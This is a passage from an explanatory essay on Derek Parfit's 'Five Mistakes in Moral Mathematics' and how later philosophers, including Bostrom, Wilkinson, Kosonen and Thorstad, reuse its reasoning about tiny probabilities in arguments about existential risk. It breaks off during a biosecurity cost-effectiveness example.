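# Parfit's five mistakes in moral mathematics and their reuse in arguments about existential risk

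## Parfit's 1984 chapter: shared, overdetermined and unnoticeable effects

"Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" is the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a book on ethics, rationality and personal identity by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit argues that people misjudge acts whose effects depend on what many others do, are very unlikely, or are too small to notice. In 2023 the philosopher David Thorstad borrowed the title phrase for a critique of how people value reductions in existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so an even chance of saving ten lives has an expected value of five lives saved. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in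 stronger versions, the overriding one.

The chapter follows a discussion of Prisoner's Dilemmas, situations in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the rest do, but everyone ends up worse off if all act that way. Parfit thought that moral motives, including concern for others, could solve many of these dilemmas. A common reply is that in a very large group a single altruistic act makes no difference, so even a pure altruist might as well not contribute. On page 67 Parfit points out that this reply, if true, would also undermine other moral motives. People who think their own contribution is useless would not be troubled by the Kantian question "What if everyone did that?", since they would be happy for everyone to withhold a useless contribution. They also would not be free-riding at anyone's expense.

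Parfit thought the reply false. He listed five mistakes, some of which lead people to it and some of which spoil their attempts to answer it:

1. The share-of-the-total view, which credits each member of a group with an equal part of what the group achieves.
2. Judging an act only by its own effects, and ignoring the effects of the set of acts to which it belongs.
3. Ignoring very small chances when they would affect very many people or come up very many times.
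4. Ignoring very small effects on very large numbers of people.
5. Ignoring imperceptible effects on very large numbers of people, that is, changes in someone's condition too small for that person to notice.

### Sharing out the credit

Parfit argues against the share-of-the-total view with two rescue stories, on pages 67 and 68. In the First Rescue Mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform would provide enough weight to raise the lift. Five people are available. Parfit imagines that he is one of them and could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on his own. If he goes, the remaining four will raise the lift without him. If all five stay, each gets credit for 100/5 = 20 lives. Because 20 is more than ten, this view implies that he should stay, and the ten other people die needlessly.

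A defender can patch the view by subtracting from the fifth rescuer's share whatever his presence takes from the others' shares. The other four would each be credited with 25 lives without him and 20 with him, so he reduces their total by 4 × 5 = 20. Subtracting this from his own share of 20 leaves him with zero, so the patched view correctly implies that he should save the ten instead.

The Second Rescue Mission is a counterexample to the patched view. This time only four people can help, the lift needs all four, and Parfit could instead save fifty lives by himself elsewhere. If he joins, his share is 100/4 = 25, with nothing to deduct. Since 25 is less than 50, the view implies he should leave, and fifty more people die than if he had joined. The obvious repair is to also credit him with any increase he causes in the others' shares. The other three each have a share of zero without him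 and 25 with him, so his credit becomes 25 + 75 = 100, and the repaired view implies he should join.

By the same reckoning, though, each of the four rescuers gets credit for all hundred lives. The credits add up to four hundred lives when only a hundred were saved, so they cannot be shares of the total. Parfit accepted this, since each rescuer does save a hundred people, with the help of the others. The repairs have turned the view into a comparison of outcomes, which he states on page 69 as principle C6: the act that benefits people most is the one whose consequence is the greatest sum of benefits minus losses, whoever else helped produce them.

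C6 departs from the ordinary meaning of "benefit" in two ways. First, an act can count as benefiting someone even if its contribution is remote, as long as the person would not have received the benefit without it. Second, an act that was enough to produce a benefit, but not needed for it, does not count as benefiting anyone. Suppose that Parfit can save either J's life or K's arm, and knows that someone else will save J if he does not. Saving J would then benefit nobody in the sense of C6, so Parfit ought to save K's arm.

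Shared credit has since returned in a more refined form. In *Shapley values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sempere (2019) argued that asking what would have happened without a given party often misleads when several parties are involved, and recommended using the Shapley value from game theory instead. A person's Shapley value is the average amount they add to what those already present can achieve, taken over every order in which the group's members could arrive. In the First Rescue Mission, Parfit adds 10 lives if he arrives first, second or third, and 100 if he arrives fourth. If he arrives fifth, he adds 10 by going elsewhere and nothing by joining the mission. His average is therefore 28 if he goes elsewhere and 26 if he joins. In the Second Rescue Mission, he adds 50 in each of the first three places. In the last place he adds 100 by joining or 50 by going elsewhere, so his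 average is 62.5 if he joins and 50 if he goes elsewhere.

So the Shapley value passes both tests. But in each case the gap between the two figures is the difference in total lives saved divided by the number of rescuers (10/5 in one mission, 50/4 in the other), so the ranking comes from the comparison C6 already makes. Shared credit can also mislead when used carelessly. Suppose a project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, another donor has irrevocably paid half, and your $1,000 could do 10 units elsewhere. An equal split credits you with only 7.5 units for finishing the project, although finishing it adds 15. Treating the earlier payment as part of the circumstances fixes this, but then only one decision is left to make, and the Shapley value reduces to C6. Shared credit may be more useful for dividing rewards, or for coordinating donors before any of them has committed.

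### Harms that nobody does alone

C6 has its own awkward consequence when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that several acts were each enough to cause it, so no single act made the difference. In Parfit's example on page 70, X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. C6 implies that neither man harmed him. Anyone who also holds that only an act's own effects can make it wrong must conclude that neither did wrong, which is absurd. Parfit kept C6 and added C7, the claim that an act may be wrong even if it harms no one, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The same holds for benefits: a person may have a duty to do something that helps nobody by itself, if it belongs to a group of acts that jointly help people.

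C8, on pages 71 and 72, uses a "smallest group" test to decide who belongs to the set. Those who together cause a harm are the smallest group of whom it is true that, had they all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. Suppose X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. If Y is simply a second murderer, Parfit wants to say that X and Y harm him together. The test gives this result, because both would have had to act differently for him to survive. If Y acts only because this is the way to save another person's life, and Parfit is about to die anyway, then Y does right and X alone is to blame. The test gives this result too, because Y would never have acted without X's poison. Without the word "smallest", one could add Fred Astaire to any such group and the condition would still hold. Chappell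 (2021) observes in *Parfit's Ethics* that it therefore matters morally whether a killer would have killed anyway.

C8 does not settle every case. If five people stand on the platform where four would do, the rescue would fail only if at least two of them stayed away. The ten possible pairs are equally small, so there is no single smallest group. On page 83, Parfit supplements C8 with a principle based on what people have reason to believe, under which nobody has a moral reason to join a group that they believe is already large enough.

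Coordination problems gave him another ground for looking at sets of acts. Chappell's version has two surgeons who can operate only together and who lose each other at a crowded station. The number of patients they save depends on which trains they catch:

| | B takes the first train | B takes the second train |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the first train** | 10 | 0 |
| **A takes the second train** | 0 | 2 |

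Parfit's table on page 72 has the same structure. If both surgeons take the second train, eight people die, even though each surgeon has done the best thing possible given what the other did. Switching alone would have cost two lives. In C9, on page 73, Parfit says that doing the best act available to you is not always enough. You should also ask whether you belong to a group that could do better, and if you can persuade that group to do so, you ought to.

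By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind about all this. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft dated 29 March 1988, he returned to the supposed error of ignoring joint effects and wrote that "the mistake was mine". The draft relies on a distinction between what is objectively right, given all the facts, and what is subjectively right, given the evidence a person has. For example, suppose ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and each shaft is equally likely. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A, closing another saves all ten if they are in shaft B, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. One ought to close the third, even though one of the other two would certainly save all ten.

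With this distinction, explaining why the shooters acted wrongly no longer requires a group principle. If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to think that his own bullet would kill, so each acted wrongly. If they plotted together, each did wrong in agreeing, because his agreement made the other man's shot more likely. Even a slight chance that the other will not fire is a reason not to shoot. That leaves the case in which they have made no agreement and each is certain that the other will fire. Here Parfit can only ask about their motives, which gives a less substantial answer than C7 did. The surgeons' case is easier, because each should expect the other to aim for the best outcome. Even if each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option, a half chance of saving ten is better than a half chance of saving two.

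### Effects too small to notice

Some small effects only need to be added up. In the Commuter's Dilemma, on page 85, a person who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time but delays a thousand others by two seconds each. These delays total 2,000 seconds, more than half an hour, though few people would think a two-second delay worth moral attention. When most people reason this way, everyone is late every day.

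Effects that no one can perceive are harder to assess, because a harm nobody can feel may not seem to be a harm. Parfit took his examples from Jonathan Glover, whom he quotes in a note on page 511. In one, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Uneasy about this, they start taking one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone's meal, but the villagers go just as hungry.

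In the Drops of Water case (p. 76), a thousand wounded men lie in the desert in agony from thirst, and a thousand altruists each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart, whose driver will share the water equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Suppose a hundred altruists have already poured, and none of the men could feel the effect of one more thousandth. If imperceptible effects never matter, the other nine hundred have no reason to add anything. Saying that each pint is as good as a full pint for one man does not help, since no man gets a full pint from any one altruist.

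Parfit's argument on pages 78 and 79 takes two assumptions that both look safe:

- (A) A person's pain cannot become better or worse by an amount that the person could not notice.
- (B) "At least as bad as" is transitive: if a pain is at least as bad in a third outcome as in a second, and at least as bad in the second as in a first, it is at least as bad in the third as in the first.

Let Outcome *n* be the outcome in which *n* altruists contribute. By (A), each man's pain in Outcome 101 is at least as bad as in Outcome 100, because he cannot tell the difference. It is at least as bad in Outcome 102 as in Outcome 101, and so on. After nine hundred such steps, it follows from (B) that the pain in Outcome 1000 is at least as bad as in Outcome 100. That would mean a whole pint relieves a desperately thirsty man no more than a tenth of a pint does, so we must reject one of the assumptions.

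Parfit gave up (A). He thought someone could mind a pain very slightly less without being able to notice the change, just as people make small errors in reporting other experiences. A reader who prefers to keep (A) must give up (B) and accept that many acts can together make a pain much worse even though none of them makes it worse. An act can then be wrong because it belongs to such a set. Either way, imperceptible effects can affect what people ought to do, which is all Parfit needed to show against the fifth mistake.

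Chappell gives a further reason to doubt (A), which he credits to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If every state in such a series felt exactly like the next, the first would feel exactly like the last, since identity is transitive, but it plainly does not. So some neighbouring states must feel different, even if the sufferer cannot tell them apart. Denying that "at least as bad as" is transitive may be barely defensible, but denying that identity is transitive is much harder to defend.

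Parfit applies the same structure to harm in the Harmless Torturers, on page 80. In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers turned a switch a thousand times on his own victim. No single turn made a perceptible difference, but by the end of the day the victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

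In 1984 Parfit had two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. If pain can worsen imperceptibly, each torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, and these small amounts add up to a great deal. Otherwise, each acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together inflicts agony. To choose between these explanations, Parfit describes the Single Torturer (p. 81). One morning only one torturer turns up. Each victim is already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as five hundred turns would produce, and he presses the button once. He acts alone, but his press has the same effect as the five-hundred-and-first turn on an ordinary day.

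Parfit was inclined to think this man acts wrongly. He knew many people who disagreed, so he based his case on what groups do together, which was less controversial. He also conceded, on page 82, that if the Single Torturer is innocent, the fifth mistake is only a special case of the second.

Parfit had to give up that concession when he later changed his mind. His 1988 draft dropped the appeal to groups, so the wrongness of the torturers' acts had to come from each act taken singly, and he now argued outright that the lone torturer does wrong. In the new version, the lone torturer is another torturer's innocent nephew, who is visiting from the country and is offered a turn on the machine. The machines are already half-primed, and Parfit says it can hardly matter whether lightning or other torturers primed them, since the victims feel the same thing. He added that the group explanation depends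 on the one based on single acts anyway, because to say who is in the group, one has to ask whose acts have real though imperceptible effects. He still thought the group explanation useful for making people feel the seriousness of what they do. He returned to the subject in a later talk, calling it the "Triviality Problem".

### Whether each act makes a difference

After 1988, then, much depends on whether single acts make a difference. Chappell argues that they do, at least on average. A thousand presses take each victim from mild pain to severe pain, so the average press contributes a thousandth of each victim's increase. Across a thousand victims, a press can therefore be expected to add as much pain as the full torture of one person. The average is the same even if most presses do nothing and a few do a lot.

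We can use the average to estimate the effect of a particular press if all the presses have the same effect, or if the torturer has no idea which ones matter, but not if he knows that his own press has no effect. Parfit also warns in his draft that where average and marginal effects differ, one should go by the marginal effect, which is the difference that this act makes given all the others. The lone torturer knows that he is making turn 501, but unless he also knows that turn 501 does nothing, the average is still his best estimate.

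Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, an essay that grew out of Parfit's chapter, gives a more general defence of judging single acts by their effects. He is defending consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. He does not appeal to group duties, because it is unclear how a group's duty becomes a duty of any one member, and he dismisses equal shares as "creative bookkeeping". His cases include a shopper who buys one factory-farmed chicken and a factory owner who adds a single particle to a sky already grey with haze. Suppose the shop orders a crate of 25 for every 25 chickens sold. A shopper who does not know the current count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more bird ordered, even though the purchase seems to change nothing.

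Julia Nefsky replied in the same year, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, that a shop reorders at a definite point, but haze and pain may have no definite point at which they become worse. A large difference between a clear sky and a grey one doesn't imply that some single particle made the sky worse, just as no single grain has to turn a scatter of sand into a heap. If "worse" is vague in this way, there may be no triggering act, and so no chance of performing one. Some later writers have found this decisive. *What Is the Point of Helping?*, which starts from the Drops of Water, calls Kagan's approach untenable for Nefsky's reasons.

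Chappell answered in a blog post, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), that either many of the contributions each make a very small difference or a few of them trigger large ones, and that the expected value is about the same either way. This seems right about pain. "Severe pain" is a vague label, but what matters morally is how much it hurts, and that comes in degrees. Nefsky's objection has more force where what matters is itself all-or-nothing and vague, if there are such things.

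Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, makes a more practical objection to Kagan, Parfit and others who reason from expected consequences. Supply chains have buffers, and another of Chappell's posts, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), reports his argument that a shopper who knows about them may have good reason to think one more purchase is nowhere near the point at which it would change anything. The expected effect of that purchase is then far below the average effect. This is a serious difficulty for the shopper, and only facts about how shops and farms place their orders can settle it. The objection has much less force against the Drops of Water, because each pint gives each man another thousandth of a pint as long as the cart has room.

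## Small chances: from votes and reactors to human extinction

The shopper's 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order is large enough to consider. In section 27 of *Reasons and Persons* (pp. 73–75), Parfit discusses the third mistake on his list, which concerns chances so small that many people would ignore them.

Parfit had already argued in *Correspondence* (1981), a letter to the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, that very tiny chances matter when the outcome would affect very many people. Two recent essays had claimed that an act utilitarian, who tries to maximise expected benefit, should ignore such chances. He replied that, if so, act utilitarians would have no reason to vote, support revolutionary movements or contribute to countless other public goods.

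### Votes and reactors

Parfit imagines an American presidential election between two candidates whom he calls Superior and Inferior. On the estimate he uses, a voter in a large state that could go either way has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding the result. There were then about 200 million Americans. Let *b* be the net benefit of Superior's victory to the average American, and *c* the cost of voting, to the voter and to anyone else. The expected net benefit of a vote is then

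(*b* × 200,000,000) / 100,000,000 − *c* = 2*b* − *c*.

Voting is worthwhile if *b* is more than half of *c*. If going to the polls costs the equivalent of $20, Superior's victory only has to be worth more than $10 to the average American. A purely selfish voter counts only his own benefit, so the victory would have to be worth more than $2 billion to him.

Parfit partly agrees with the objection that it is irrational to consider such tiny chances at all. He accepts that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million risk of a single death. But few people would call it irrational for a nuclear engineer to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is one millionth in the first case and one in the second. His exception for low stakes makes sense as a way of saving effort, since a tiny chance with little at stake will hardly ever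 change which act is best.

The letter stopped there. In the book, Parfit added a second argument about the engineers. Suppose each of many reactor components has a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe, and that the designers ignore all chances of that size. Ten reactors with a thousand such components each would run the risk 10,000 times a day, and a million times in a hundred days. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million runs is

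1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

Repetition and large numbers of people support Parfit's conclusion in different ways. Repetition turns many small chances into one large chance. A catastrophe is then more likely than not, so even an engineer with no interest in expected value has a reason to fix the components. Large numbers of people raise the stakes but leave the chance small, so the argument also needs the premise that a small chance of a huge harm matters in proportion to the harm.

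A single attempt to prevent human extinction could affect a very large number of people, but nobody can repeat it a million times. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The 63% figure therefore doesn't support making the attempt. The argument for it has to rely on Parfit's bolder claim on page 75: "When the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored."

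### Multiplying by the whole future

In the last section of the book, on pages 453 and 454, Parfit argues that human extinction would be worse than most people suppose. He compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He says most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

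His reason is the length of the future that only the second war would destroy. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If that billion years were a single day, five thousand years of civilisation would last about 0.4 seconds. Parfit expected agreement both from classical utilitarians and from people who care little about the sum of happiness. The first group would mourn the lost happiness, and the second would mourn the loss of future achievements in science, the arts and the progress towards a just world.

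Parfit compares only outcomes there, and gives no probabilities. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied one in a 2013 paper, *Existential risk prevention as global priority*. Even leaving out space colonisation and minds run as software, Bostrom put the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than the value of 10^16 human lives. The number is easy to reconstruct from Parfit's billion years. If a billion people are alive at any time and each lives for about a century, then 10^16 people, or ten quadrillion, will live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. Bostrom multiplied this by a reduction in risk of one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8:

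10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

So a barely measurable reduction in the risk is worth at least a hundred million lives. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad quotes this passage at the start of his series and disputes the numbers behind it.

Bostrom's 10^-8 is one in 100 million, the same chance that Parfit gives his voter. Anyone who accepts the argument for voting therefore cannot reject Bostrom's calculation merely because the chance is too small. Parfit wrote that large numbers "roughly cancel out" the smallness of a chance, and they do in his examples, where the voter can expect to produce two average benefits and the engineer's risk amounts to one expected death. Bostrom multiplies the chance by a number so large that the product is still enormous.

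### Pascal's mugging

Four years earlier, Bostrom had described a case in which this kind of reasoning seems to go badly wrong. *Pascal's mugging* (2009) is a dialogue that grew out of informal discussions by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In it, a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger reward later. At first Pascal sensibly replies that the more money the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver it.

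The mugger then offers magic instead of money. The forum post *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes the figures. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He would break even, on average, if the mugger promised 10 quadrillion extra happy days. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, so Pascal's expected gain is a hundred happy days in exchange for one. Pascal admits that he can see no flaw in the mathematics.

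Pascal could protect himself by cutting his estimate of the chance at least as fast as the mugger raises the offer. Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that this defence fails if Pascal accepts some fixed chance, however small, that the mugger can deliver any finite amount. The mugger can then keep raising the offer until it is worth taking.

Kosonen uses a dialogue to show that maximising expected value need not pay off in the long run, though people often defend it by saying that it does. Every fifty years, for a billion years, Satan offers humanity a toss of a biased coin. Tails means fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth, and heads means an immense number of happy planets. In one version, the chance of getting at least one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). If the prize is big enough, accepting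 always has a higher expected value than refusing, so humanity accepts every time and almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

The general view behind these choices is called fanaticism, the view that any certain good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently large good. Wilkinson (2020) gives its fullest defence in *In defense of fanaticism*, published in *Ethics* in 2022. In Wilkinson's central case, Dyson's Wager, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance, perhaps one in 10^100, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. It has the higher expected value, and still would if the bednets saved a billion people. The same is true if the number of possible future lives is finite but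 large enough.

Wilkinson names Parfit among the few defenders of such verdicts, citing section 27. That reading is fair if the value of an outcome has no upper limit, because weighting each outcome by its exact probability then lets a large enough prize outweigh any certain good, however unlikely the prize is. But one can take a small chance into account without treating it as decisive, and none of Parfit's examples in that section involves giving up a great certain good for a gamble that will almost certainly fail.

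Many people object that fanaticism is absurd. Wilkinson answers that intuition handles small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. This is a reason to distrust the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, though hardly a reason to think the opposite. Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024) continues the dispute in the same journal.

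### The price of refusing

The better argument for fanaticism is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. The second swap lowers the chance of living on from 99.9% to about 99.8% but raises the expected years of life from 9.99 to about 99.8, so refusing it would seem absurdly cautious.

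Every later swap has the same terms. After 50,000 of them, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, and its owner dies that night. Like Parfit's series of imperceptible changes in pain, the argument has a structure that forces a choice between principles that all look safe. One can accept the final ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness; refuse some swap along the way, however large the increase in the prize, which they call timidity; or deny that "better than" is transitive. They are not inclined to reject transitivity, and most of their paper is about the other two options.

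Timidity is easiest to justify if value has a ceiling, because near the ceiling even a vastly bigger prize adds almost nothing. But then what someone should do today may depend on how well things went in places that nobody can affect. If enough good had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world could already be so close to the ceiling that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value. Wilkinson makes a similar objection about events in ancient Egypt. Parfit had also rejected one view with a ceiling, on the grounds that it limits the value that a greater quantity of good can add in any period but not the badness that suffering can add (p. 449).

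Another way to be timid is to leave value unlimited but ignore small enough probabilities. Bradley Monton proposed this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He called it Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in 1714. Nicholas Smith had defended a similar rule in 2014, though Wilkinson notes that Smith's rule need not exclude fanaticism. On the reading Smith prefers, the threshold for a gamble with finitely many outcomes is below the probability of the least likely one, so the rule would not ignore any outcome of a finite gamble like the mugger's.

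Beckstead and Thomas find a basic fault in the simple version of discounting. Suppose someone is offered an even chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold. If these count as separate outcomes, discounting means ignoring all of them, which makes the offer worthless.

Their repaired rule, tail discounting, applies the threshold to the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes and uses those extremes only to break ties. It handles the ten years correctly but gives strange results near the threshold. It ranks a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives as no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life, even if the two chances differ by only trillionths of a percent. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of discounting either leads to verdicts as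 fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences.

Recklessness has absurd implications too. Consider a game that gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite. Whatever a player wins, she should be willing to give it up for another go, even though she knows the next prize will be finite too. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless view allows a game of this kind, given the modest principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The reckless must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Since both sides have absurd implications, neither can refute the other just by pointing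 them out, and the mugging alone does not refute Parfit's sentence about high stakes.

### When everyone ignores the same chance

Parfit's reactors pose a further problem for discounting, because engineers who ignore each one-in-a-million chance will end up ignoring a combined chance of 63%. Kosonen reports that Monton and Smith both answer that a person should consider similar choices together, and should not discount their chances if the combined chance is above the threshold. This answer works for one engineer with many components, but not for many people who each choose once.

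Kosonen's example is an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Suppose there are a million defence systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. Using a system leaves its operator slightly worse off. If all of them fire, the chance of stopping the asteroid is again about 63%. But operators who ignore tiny chances consider only their own small loss, so none of them fires. Parfit called this structure an Each-We Dilemma, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but everyone together does worse.

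The same can happen with donations. Kosonen discusses the case of Shivani, a donor with $10,000. She can save about two lives by giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation, or give it to AI safety and lower the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century by one in 10 billion. On this estimate, the chance of the catastrophe itself is one in 1,000. Shivani might well take a risk of that size into account but ignore her own, much smaller chance of preventing it, in which case she should give to the Against Malaria Foundation.

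Kosonen responds by considering what all the donors can do together. A hundred thousand donations of that size come to $1 billion, which on the same estimates would lower the risk by at least one in 100,000. Kosonen argues that if people should reason collectively in this way, discounting does not defeat longtermism, and that otherwise discounting leads to disasters like the asteroid and is itself implausible. The first half of this argument depends on where the threshold lies. Beckstead and Thomas use one in 100,000 as an illustration, and anyone with a higher threshold could still ignore the effect of the whole $1 billion.

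Parfit's reactor argument relies on repetition, so it could not support a single attempt to prevent extinction. Kosonen's remedy supports some such attempts by counting other people's efforts in place of repetition. But this works only if the attempts do not all succeed or fail together. A googolplex of people could pay Pascal's mugger without making success any more likely, since either he has magical powers or he does not.

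### Measured chances and guesses

The source of a probability also matters. Parfit admits that the probability in his voting calculation is hard to estimate, because one cannot assume that every pattern of votes is equally likely. But polls and past results provide some evidence, and engineers can test a reactor's components. Pascal made up his one in 10 quadrillion on the spot. He has no more reason to think that paying the mugger will bring him a vast number of happy days than that some other stranger will reward him for refusing. A voter faces no such symmetry, since a vote for Superior plainly makes Superior more likely to win.

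Efforts to prevent extinction lie between these cases. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger returns with a case built on the same ten quadrillion future people, and this time Pascal can check the premises. Astronomers can estimate how long the Earth will remain habitable, but it is much harder to know whether a particular grant lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, by one in 100 trillion, or not at all. A large error in the size of the effect need not undermine Bostrom's calculation, since even a reduction of one in 100 trillion would be worth a hundred lives. An error about its direction is more serious, because if the grant is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected value is zero, however many people the future might hold.

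Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is difficult to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining the case for seat belts, voting and safer reactors. Kokotajlo also thinks it naive to say that reducing existential risk should come first even if the chance of preventing extinction were one in a quadrillion. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, rejects a related argument from seat belts and helmets by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill. The post argues that wearing a seat belt makes sense because it reduces the overall risk from many journeys, and that this does not justify arbitrary sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. The same reasoning applies to safer reactors. Of Kokotajlo's three examples, only voting depends on a single small chance of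 affecting a great many people, and people can estimate that chance from how others vote.

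## Thorstad's three corrections, 2023

Most of the objections to Bostrom's calculation so far concern whether one should multiply a tiny chance by a vast number of lives at all. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the multiplication but argues that longtermists' answers are far too high. He published the first part of the argument on his blog on 27 May, as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, and the full working paper in July. Thorstad's CV lists the paper as forthcoming in the journal *Ethics*, with "Three" dropped from the title.

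For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts his opponents' assumptions that more total welfare makes an outcome better, even when it belongs to people who would not otherwise have existed, and that acts should be judged by the expected value of their results. He does not appeal to risk aversion or to a rule for ignoring tiny chances, because such objections are hard to defend given the longtermists' estimates. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, for example, estimated that early searches for dangerous asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each, and it is hard to argue against saving lives at that price. Thorstad also models only extinction, leaving out catastrophes that would cripple humanity without killing everyone.

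### Surviving ten million centuries

To gain all the lives in Bostrom's calculation, humanity has to survive for another billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad therefore separates period risk, the chance of catastrophe within one stretch of time, from cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over many such stretches. If the risk is *r* in every century, the cumulative risk over *N* centuries follows the same formula as the risk from Parfit's reactors:

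1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

If the risk in each century is *r*, humanity's chance of lasting the full billion years is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. For that chance to be at least 10^-8, *r* can be no more than about 1.8 × 10^-6. (The working paper gives 1.6 × 10^-6, an error that doesn't affect the argument.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20%, which is about 100,000 times higher. If the risk stayed at 20%, the chance of lasting a billion years would be about one in 10^969,100, and removing this century's risk would only multiply that chance by 1.25.

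Bostrom's reduction also has to be absolute, which means it subtracts a fixed amount from the risk, whereas a relative reduction removes a fraction of it. If the risk is 20%, a 10% relative reduction lowers it to 18%, while an absolute reduction of ten percentage points lowers it to 10%. Thorstad treats this distinction as minor, since the two measures differ only by a factor of five at that level of risk.

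Thorstad concludes that even a reduction of one millionth of a percentage point in cumulative risk may require an enormous fall in the risk per century. He also concludes that people alive now can do something about the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but very little about the risk a million centuries from now.

The calculation behind the first conclusion shows how safe humanity would have to become, but a donor need not bring about all of that safety. If risk is going to fall for other reasons, as the time of perils hypothesis holds, the donor only has to help humanity survive until then. Thorstad mostly sets that hypothesis aside in this paper. His second conclusion, which doesn't depend on it, leads him to treat long-term safety as a coordination problem between generations. If one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, a hundred thousand others must run no risk at all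 to bring the average down to one in a million. Each generation bears the burden of its own caution while later ones get most of the benefit, and none can punish its successors for being careless.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord praised this part of the paper in a comment on the forum post *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. His proposed strategies include a constitution for humanity that would give each generation a shrinking share of a fixed budget of risk.

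### The risks that remain

Thorstad's second correction concerns background risk, the existential risk from sources an intervention does not affect. If people today can lower the risk only in nearby centuries, the value of doing so depends on how long humanity would survive afterwards. His main example comes from biosecurity.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considered spending $250 billion to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to international standards and keep them there for a century. They assumed that this would reduce ordinary biological threats by 20%. They allowed only a 1% relative reduction in the risk of extinction, because anyone who built a pathogen capable of killing everyone would probably design it to overcome medical defences. The cost per life-year saved is then

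*C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*),

where *C* is the $250 billion, *N* the number of biological extinctions expected per century, *L* the life-years lost in one, and *R* the 1% reduction. For *L* they used 10^16, which is what ten billion people would live through in a million years. That is about how long a typical mammalian species lasts.

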